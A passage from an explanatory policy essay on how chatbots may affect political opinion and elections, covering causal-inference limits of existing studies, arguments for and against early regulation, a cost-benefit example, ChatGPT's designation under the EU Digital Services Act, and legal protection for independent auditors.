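It is also uncertain whether ChatGPT caused them. There was no forum without ChatGPT that winter to serve as a control, so the estimate includes the effects of anything else that made the winter of 2022–23 different from the one before. When the team repeated the analysis as if the release had happened three weeks, six months or a year earlier, they found no similar polarisation. That makes the midterm elections on 8 November an unlikely explanation, but it cannot rule out events after the release. One such event was Republicans' struggle to elect a Speaker of the House in January 2023, the subject of the paper's own example of a ChatGPT comment. It could easily have affected a measure that relies on the vocabulary of members of Congress.

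Wang and colleagues could not see who had used ChatGPT, so they inferred it from the text. They labelled the 30% of comments that a detector rated least likely to be human as "LLM-assisted", and found that these comments moved further towards the views of the post they answered. They suggest that ChatGPT was agreeing with whatever it replied to. But the detector must have misjudged many comments, because it gave the average comment only a 29% chance of being human, even though three of the study's four three-month periods came before ChatGPT existed. The comments it flagged also tended to be longer, and a long reply may simply repeat more of the original post's vocabulary.

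The slant changed most among people who seldom commented, whose writing also showed the strongest signs of AI use. Toxicity fell mainly among frequent commenters, and it fell even in comments that the detector classed as human. The team attributes this to polite AI comments making other people more polite. That would be a benefit, but something else could have reduced toxicity on the forum that winter. The study provides good evidence of a small change in what people wrote and much weaker evidence that ChatGPT caused it. Wang and colleagues point out that the study cannot show that anyone's beliefs changed.

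### Help with official procedures

Some helpful effects would not show up in any measure of opinion. Government services accounted for about a fifth of the political conversations in WildChat, and Zu argues that chatbots may be handling requests that people would otherwise have taken to agency websites or human helpers, or not made at all. Earlier research cited in the paper found that complicated procedures deter eligible people from claiming benefits, particularly those with few resources. A chatbot that explains a form clearly could therefore help someone get money they are entitled to.

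But Zu analysed users' questions and not the chatbots' replies, so the study is evidence that people want help but doesn't show whether the help was good. The net benefit also depends on what people would have done without the chatbot. Suppose 100 people apply for a benefit only because a chatbot explained the form, and 80 of them succeed. Another 300 use the chatbot but would have succeeded with the agency's own guide. The chatbot's mistakes cause 15 of them to miss out, so the net gain is 65 people. If its error rate in the second group were 30% instead of 5%, 90 people would miss out, a net loss of 10.

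An agency could measure this by offering a chatbot to a random half of the people who start an application, then counting how many in each half get the benefit. This is much easier than measuring an effect on public opinion, because the agency already records the outcome.

### Why population effects are hard to identify

Nobody can observe the same country with and without chatbots. A researcher could compare users with non-users, but users may have been younger, more curious or more interested in politics to begin with. Non-users also read posts that others drafted with ChatGPT and talk to friends who asked Grok, so they are not an unexposed control group.

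Comparing a country before and after chatbots is no easier. An election, a war or a change in a social network's rules can alter opinions in the same month that a company releases a new model. Researchers also have no general record of which answers people saw, so, as Metaxa and Engler point out, they cannot study afterwards how those answers affected voting. A monitor could show that a chatbot was giving a wrong deadline in October, but only conversation logs or chat histories donated by users could show how many people received it.

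Small effects also require very large samples. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a simple experiment needs roughly this many people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / d² = 9,800 / d²

A researcher would need about 15,000 people per group to detect the 0.8-point effect from the first example, and about 1.5 million per group to detect the 0.08-point effect. Measuring opinions beforehand can reduce these numbers considerably, but even then an ordinary survey would have little chance of detecting the smaller effect.

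#### Staggered releases and outages

Researchers get a better comparison when a company introduces a feature in some places before others. If Google brought election summaries to half the American states in September and the rest in December, researchers could compare how visits to news sites changed in each group during the autumn. The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. It would fail if Google started with the states where it expected people to use the feature most. Choosing the order at random would solve that problem.

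An unexpected outage cuts off all of a chatbot's users at once for a few hours. Researchers could check whether Reddit comments became less alike or more hostile during those hours, and whether more people visited news sites. They would need several outages, because one could coincide with a big news story. But an outage is too short to reveal slow changes in belief, and some users will wait or switch to another chatbot. Finding no change would therefore be only weak evidence that years of access to chatbots have no effect.

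#### Randomised access

Researchers can't stop people from using chatbots, but they can randomly encourage some people to use them more. Suppose they give half of a large group a free subscription before an election. In that half, 50% ask a chatbot about the candidates, compared with 30% in the other half, and the average score on a knowledge test is 0.4 points higher. If the subscription affects knowledge only by getting more people to ask, the effect on those it persuaded to ask is:

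0.4 / (0.50 − 0.30) = 2 points

This would still miss any effect on people who never use a chatbot. To measure that, researchers could randomise whole communities. They might offer a writing assistant to 10% of members in some online forums and 60% in others, then compare only the members who were not offered it. If those members became more polite in the forums where more people were offered it, the explanation Wang and colleagues proposed for r/politics would be much more convincing. The researchers would need many forums, because members of the same forum influence one another.

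Platforms could run some of these experiments more cheaply than anyone else. X could hide Grok's replies from a random share of readers and measure whether those readers shared more false posts. Google could switch off summaries for a random 1% of users and count their visits to news sites. Outsiders could run a smaller version with a browser extension that hides the summaries for half of a group of volunteers, although the volunteers may not search like everyone else.

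## Whether to act before the evidence is complete

Experiments like these would take years, and X and Google have no obligation to run them. Nobody has measured how chatbots affect a national election, and perhaps nobody will for a long time. Meanwhile, the companies keep changing their chatbots, voters keep asking the chatbots questions, and governments have to decide whether to act.

How much incomplete evidence matters depends on what a government wants to do. Paying a university to save chatbots' answers is a small step that a government can reverse at any time. Forbidding chatbots to discuss candidates would affect millions of people, including many who now get good answers. People who argue about whether to "act now" often have different measures in mind.

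### Reasons not to wait

A researcher in 2030 studying whether chatbots affected the 2026 midterms will have only the chatbot answers that somebody saved in 2026. Metaxa and Engler doubt that companies will provide them. They point out that after two decades of social media, researchers still cannot rely on platforms for data, and that the rules for access have kept changing. A company may also no longer have the conversations, since privacy law and its own promises to users limit how long it can keep them.

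David Collingridge described a wider version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology easily but know too little about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time they know, firms and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. When ChatGPT was new, a rule on how chatbots answer election questions would have disrupted hardly anyone. Today it would affect hundreds of millions of users and every company that has built a product on the same models.

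Collingridge, whom people often cite in favour of early regulation, worried just as much about decisions that nobody can undo. He recommended options whose faults would show up quickly and be easy to correct. A law that expires after one election cycle would meet that standard better than a permanent one.

Medicine offers a precedent for acting without knowing the mechanism. In his 1965 lecture *The Environment and Disease*, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who had helped to link smoking to lung cancer, listed nine things to consider before concluding that one thing causes another. One was a plausible biological mechanism, but he did not require it, because what seems plausible depends on what biologists know at the time. One of his examples was John Snow's study of cholera in London in 1854. There were 71 deaths per 10,000 houses among those that received sewage-polluted water, and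 5 per 10,000 among those supplied by a rival company. This difference was reason enough to change the water, decades before most doctors accepted that a bacterium caused the disease.

Hill argued that incomplete evidence does not give anyone "a freedom to ignore the knowledge we already have". But he also wanted stronger evidence for actions that would do more harm if they were mistaken. He would accept slight evidence for restricting a drug for morning sickness, since being wrong would do little harm. He wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or burn a fuel they disliked. By that standard, audits in which about one answer in eight on voting was wrong or outdated would easily justify making chatbots link to the election office, but not stopping adults from asking about candidates. The evidence about public opinion is also much weaker than Snow's. He found a ratio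 of 14 to one, whereas a chatbot's effect on a whole electorate may be a fraction of a percentage point, and researchers have no comparison group like the rival company's customers.

Waiting for better evidence is itself a decision, and some people gain from it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell recall that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. They also argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements for independent risk assessments and reports on how a system behaves after its release. The tobacco comparison is limited, because tobacco companies had good evidence of harm in their own files, and nothing so far suggests that OpenAI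 or Google has similar evidence about public debate. But the companies do have logs that could be used to count how many people received a wrong deadline.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but governments that wait for strong evidence may be unprepared when the harm arrives. One partial solution the report mentions is to agree in advance on a response that new evidence would trigger. For instance, a state could decide that if a monitor finds wrong registration deadlines in more than 5% of a chatbot's answers shortly before an election, the company must direct questions about deadlines to the official site until it fixes the errors.

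A government that does nothing in the meantime also leaves political choices to OpenAI, xAI and their competitors. Metaxa and Engler stress that developers already decide, intentionally or not, how to trade free expression against safety and neutrality against accuracy.

### Reasons for caution

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later oversaw regulation in the Obama administration, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precaution alone cannot guide decisions. A strong precautionary principle forbids anything that might cause serious harm until someone shows that it is safe. But regulating and doing nothing can also cause serious harm, so if applied consistently, the principle would forbid every option. Strict drug trials, for example, keep dangerous medicines off the market but also delay some that would have saved lives.

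A ban on chatbots' answers about voting would do similar harm. Most such answers in the October audit were accurate and up to date. Without a chatbot, some people would find the official site, but others would not look. Sunstein thinks people overlook harms like this because they are less vivid. A screenshot of Claude giving the wrong deadline may be shared widely, while a voter's failure to find a polling station because a chatbot refused to help would probably go unnoticed. Sunstein objects to regulators who consider the risks on only one side, but he accepts weaker forms of precaution, including the idea that a lack of certainty is no excuse for inaction, and he would take special care over possible catastrophes.

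History gives some reason to discount alarm about new media. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham claimed in *Seduction of the Innocent* that comic books were turning children to crime. The US Senate held hearings, and frightened publishers adopted a code that kept most crime and horror out of comics. Carol Tilley went through Wertham's papers and reported in *Seducing the Innocent* (2012) that he had altered and exaggerated his evidence. The last big publishers didn't abandon the code until 2011, so a precaution with very poor support lasted more than half a century.

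Fears about Facebook's algorithm also went beyond the evidence. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) found no significant effect on polarisation when some users were given a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. But *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its ordinary feed during the experiment, which reduced the amount of untrustworthy news, so the users with the ordinary feed had seen an unusual version of Facebook. A sceptic who wants to show that fears about chatbots are exaggerated will also need good records of how the chatbots behaved.

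Some media have had real effects. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) compared American towns where cable companies had added Fox News by 2000 with towns where they had not. They estimated that the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, which can decide a close election. Earlier false alarms are a reason to doubt confident predictions about chatbots, but not a reason to assume they will have no effect.

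Regulation can also strengthen the companies it is meant to restrain. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* that within a week of the EU's data protection law taking effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, including those owned by Google and Facebook, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising. A university team that wants to offer voters a small tool like BallotBot might give up if it had to pay for the lawyers and auditors that OpenAI can afford.

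Perhaps the greatest danger is that governments will decide what counts as a fair answer. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. China goes much further and requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Metaxa and Engler doubt that political neutrality is always good for the public because, they write, echo chambers and misinformation are more pervasive in right-wing discourse. A conservative could reasonably object to regulators who share that view supervising chatbots' answers, and a liberal could object to Trump's appointees doing so. Recording answers does not remove the danger, since Missouri's complaint began with a test of several chatbots.

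### A worked example

With some invented numbers, the same uncertainty supports recording what chatbots do but not restricting them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that chatbots are doing serious harm to public debate, and otherwise they do no harm worth counting. A government is considering an archive of chatbots' answers and a restriction on political answers. The restriction's cost consists mostly of useful answers that people would no longer get. If the harm is serious, it amounts to 500 million, and the restriction would halve it. A measure is worth taking on its own if the chance of serious harm, p, multiplied by the benefit in that case, B, is greater than the cost, C:

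p × B > C

| In millions | Archive | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 100 |
| Benefit if the harm is serious | 50 | 250 |
| Expected benefit at a 10% chance | 5 | 25 |
| Expected gain or loss | +4 | −75 |
| Chance of serious harm at which the measure breaks even | 2% | 40% |

The archive would not be worth its cost if the chance of serious harm were below 2%, or if its value in the event of serious harm were below 10 million, perhaps because nobody analysed the archive. The restriction would become worthwhile if it cost less than 25 million or if the harm were greater than 2 billion. Making it more effective would not be enough, because even a restriction that removed the harm entirely would have an expected benefit of 50 million, half its cost.

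The archive's 50 million could come from the restriction itself. If the government knew for certain that the harm was serious, imposing the restriction would gain it 250 − 100 = 150 million. An archive that led the government to that decision later might be worth a third as much, because the harm would continue while researchers gathered evidence and because they might miss it. On these assumptions, restricting at once is better than recording first only if:

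250p − 100 > 50p − 1, or p > 49.5%

At 45% the restriction would be worth more than it cost, yet the government would still do better to record first.

Recording might be even cheaper than this, since the monitors described earlier cost tens of thousands of dollars a year or less in API fees. But the archive in the example contains answers to researchers' own questions. If an archive held users' conversations, one bad leak could easily do more harm than the archive did good.

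The 10% chance of serious harm is the least reliable of these figures, and no experiment so far can settle it. But some decisions do not require a precise estimate. Given the other figures, someone who puts the chance at 3% and someone who puts it at 35% should both support the archive and oppose the restriction.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The European Union has acted on the basis of how many people use a service. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services that carry or find other people's content, and the strictest rules apply to those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category that had contained only Google Search and Bing. ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to come under the strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT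 designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

The European Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, cites the companies' declared user numbers as the basis for the decision. The Commission did not have to show that ChatGPT had harmed anyone, and PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) stresses that designation is not a finding of wrongdoing.

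The worked example helps explain why a legislator might choose size as the trigger. A risk assessment may cost nearly as much for a service with one million users as for one with 150 million, but its possible benefit grows with the number of users. The threshold also spares small companies, which partly addresses the worry about entrenching large ones. Still, size is a crude guide to risk. Claude had the highest error rate on voting questions in the October audit, but the Commission has not designated it.

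OpenAI calculated the figure of 159.1 million itself, and its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that the figure covers only ChatGPT's search features. Companies choose how to count their users, but the Commission can reject their method if it gives sufficient reasons. The Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) attributes this rule to a court judgment of 14 October about Stripchat, an adult site. Stripchat had reported about 31 million users, partly by excluding visitors who left after one page, while the Commission counted about 62 million. A similar dispute would hardly matter for ChatGPT, because even half of its declared figure is well above the threshold.

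### What OpenAI will have to do

OpenAI must assess the systemic risks to society that arise from the design, functioning and use of its service, including harm to elections, civic debate and media pluralism. It must do this every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. It must also take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. An independent auditor will check its compliance every year. The maximum fine is 6% of global annual turnover, according to Mondaq.

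A useful assessment would measure how often ChatGPT gives wrong voting rules in each of the EU's official languages, and whether its answers vary with the user's politics. The DSA doesn't prescribe such measurements, so OpenAI could write mostly about its policies. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, warn that the risk reports do not establish whether companies keep their users safe. But auditors can be tough. Pornhub's auditor rejected the company's reasons for refusing to verify ages across the site and rated it non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running. The repeated finding suggests that a bad audit does not quickly change a company's behaviour.

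A company can also leave the most important system out of its risk reports. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had produced three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok as a potential risk, even though Grok answers users on X. She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a "related system". The Commission opened an investigation into Grok in January 2026, but Vergnolle was still awaiting the outcome in December.

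The designation also gives outside researchers new rights under Article 40 of the DSA. Once vetted by a national regulator, they can request unpublished company data that they need to study systemic risks. They could ask OpenAI how many people in Germany asked about postal voting before an election, or request a random sample of such conversations without personal details. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. The route may be difficult, since applicants had withdrawn six of the eight requests that Germany's regulator received by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land.

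Researchers who have not been vetted, including those at non-profits, have a right to data publicly accessible on a service's interface. This covers most of what people write on Reddit, but nearly every ChatGPT answer appears in a private conversation. For ChatGPT, the right may therefore cover little more than shared links, unless regulators decide that it also lets researchers query ChatGPT automatically.

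The DSA requires OpenAI to keep a public archive of the advertisements shown in ChatGPT, but not of the chatbot's answers. ChatGPT began to show advertisements in Europe in August 2026. OpenAI will have to record each one, with the advertiser and the targeting criteria, and keep the record for a year after the advertisement last appears.

### Chat without search, and the start date

The Commission, quoted in Business Standard, reasons that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web". This leaves open whether the strict rules cover answers ChatGPT gives without searching. A voter in Cologne could ask about postal voting twice and get one answer from the web and another from the model's training. Answers without citations did badly in the June audit, so a narrow reading of the law could exclude the answers that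 most need checking.

Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, but that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. They think the chat function may count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to assess anyway. This is plausible because search and chat share an interface, and a user may not notice which one produced her answer. MLex reports that a group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether it regards search and chat as one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps.

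In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Marco Bassini of Tilburg University points out that the DSA treats a search engine as a neutral intermediary for material that other people produce, while ChatGPT writes most of its output itself. The legal definition allows results in any format, so a written summary of web pages can qualify, but an answer that ChatGPT gives without searching fits the definition less well.

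Bassini also points out that the largest services must offer at least one recommendation option that does not rely on profiling. If that rule covers personalised answers, a user could ask for a version of ChatGPT that ignores what it has inferred about her politics. But nobody has yet established which parts of a chatbot count as a recommendation system.

Tobias Mast, a legal scholar quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026), considers the classification reasonable even though some provisions fit chatbots imperfectly. When he commented on 3 September, the Commission had not yet published the decision itself. The scope may become clearer through supervision or a wider review of the DSA. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reports that the review will examine which services the law covers and that the Commission aims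 to finish by November 2027.

Reports also differ on when the new duties begin. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, says OpenAI has four months but puts the deadline at the end of November, which would be only three months. PPC Land gives the end of December, and the Commission's notice says "by January 2027". The last two are consistent because the four months start when OpenAI is notified of the decision, and would end on 31 December if that happened on the day of the announcement. The duties therefore did not yet apply in early December 2026.

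Outsiders may have to wait much longer to read OpenAI's first assessment, because companies can publish after the audit. The first services the Commission designated, in April 2023, published their assessments in November 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI's would appear around March 2028, almost a year after the next French presidential election. A measure can therefore take effect before anyone has proved harm and still come too late for a particular election. Penalties can take even longer. The Commission designated the shopping site Temu in May 2024 and fined it in May 2026 for an inadequate risk assessment.

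### Manipulation and neutrality

The DSA applies to services, while the EU's AI Act also regulates the models behind them. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks a company must assess. The code defines this as strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised messages.

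That definition fits a campaign that uses a model to argue with voters, and the persuasion experiments are good evidence that models can do this. It is a poor fit for a chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline, because nobody intends the error, and it may not cover a chatbot that habitually agrees with its users. The assessment also concerns what a model could do, whereas the harm depends on how the company sets up its product and who uses it. Outsiders may learn little from the assessment, because companies report to the EU's AI Office and must publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce the risks. Companies can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but must still comply with the Act.

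President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) uses the US government's power as a customer to require truthful and ideologically neutral models. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because a company broke these rules and failed to correct the problem, the company must pay the costs of removing the model.

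The order covers only what companies sell to the government, and a government may reasonably insist that its own software not campaign for a party. But the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma and gives no comparable example from the right. Neutrality is also difficult to measure. The Washington Post's result for GPT-5.5 depended heavily on the instructions and questions used, so an agency could pass or fail the same model by choosing its test. A company that builds one model for everyone might also adjust it to suit the government, and the order would then affect the answers voters get.

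The order's disclosure rule is easier to defend than the rest. It lets companies show that they comply by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results. If agencies published that material, outsiders could use it whether or not they agreed with the government's idea of neutrality. A future administration with a different idea could keep the disclosure rule and drop the rest.

### Protection for auditors

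Anyone who sends a chatbot thousands of test questions may break the company's terms of use. The company can close their account, and they may fear a lawsuit. Midjourney banned an artist who was testing whether its image generator reproduced scenes from films. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) propose two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow rules for reporting problems. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts, or would at least give them an independent appeal.

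A company's promise of protection is better than nothing, but the company can withdraw it after an embarrassing audit. Metaxa and Engler want legislators to provide it instead. Existing American law has offered only limited help. In 2024 US officials refused to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from the copyright law against bypassing digital locks, partly because they thought researchers' difficulties came from platforms' terms and account bans, which an exemption would not change.

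Companies have reasonable objections. A propagandist could pose as a researcher to find out which false pages a chatbot repeats, and a competitor could collect answers to train its own model. Heavy automated use also costs money. A law could deal with much of this by requiring auditors to register, say who funds them, stay below a fixed number of requests and protect any personal data they come across. Registration would have to be quick, because an auditor who waits six months for approval could miss the election they meant to study. Journalists should probably not have to register for small tests like NPR's, since a government could otherwise block its critics' tests by refusing to register them.

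By the reasoning in the worked example, such a law would be worth passing even with little evidence of harm, because it would cost companies and taxpayers little and a legislature could repeal it if people abused it. It would also help those who think the fears are exaggerated, because they need audits to prove that they are right.

The DSA may give European researchers some protection. When the Commission fined X 120 million euros in December 2025, one of the breaches was that X's terms stopped eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves. If regulators decide that sending ChatGPT a weekly set of automated questions counts as access to public data, OpenAI could not use its terms to stop eligible researchers from doing so.
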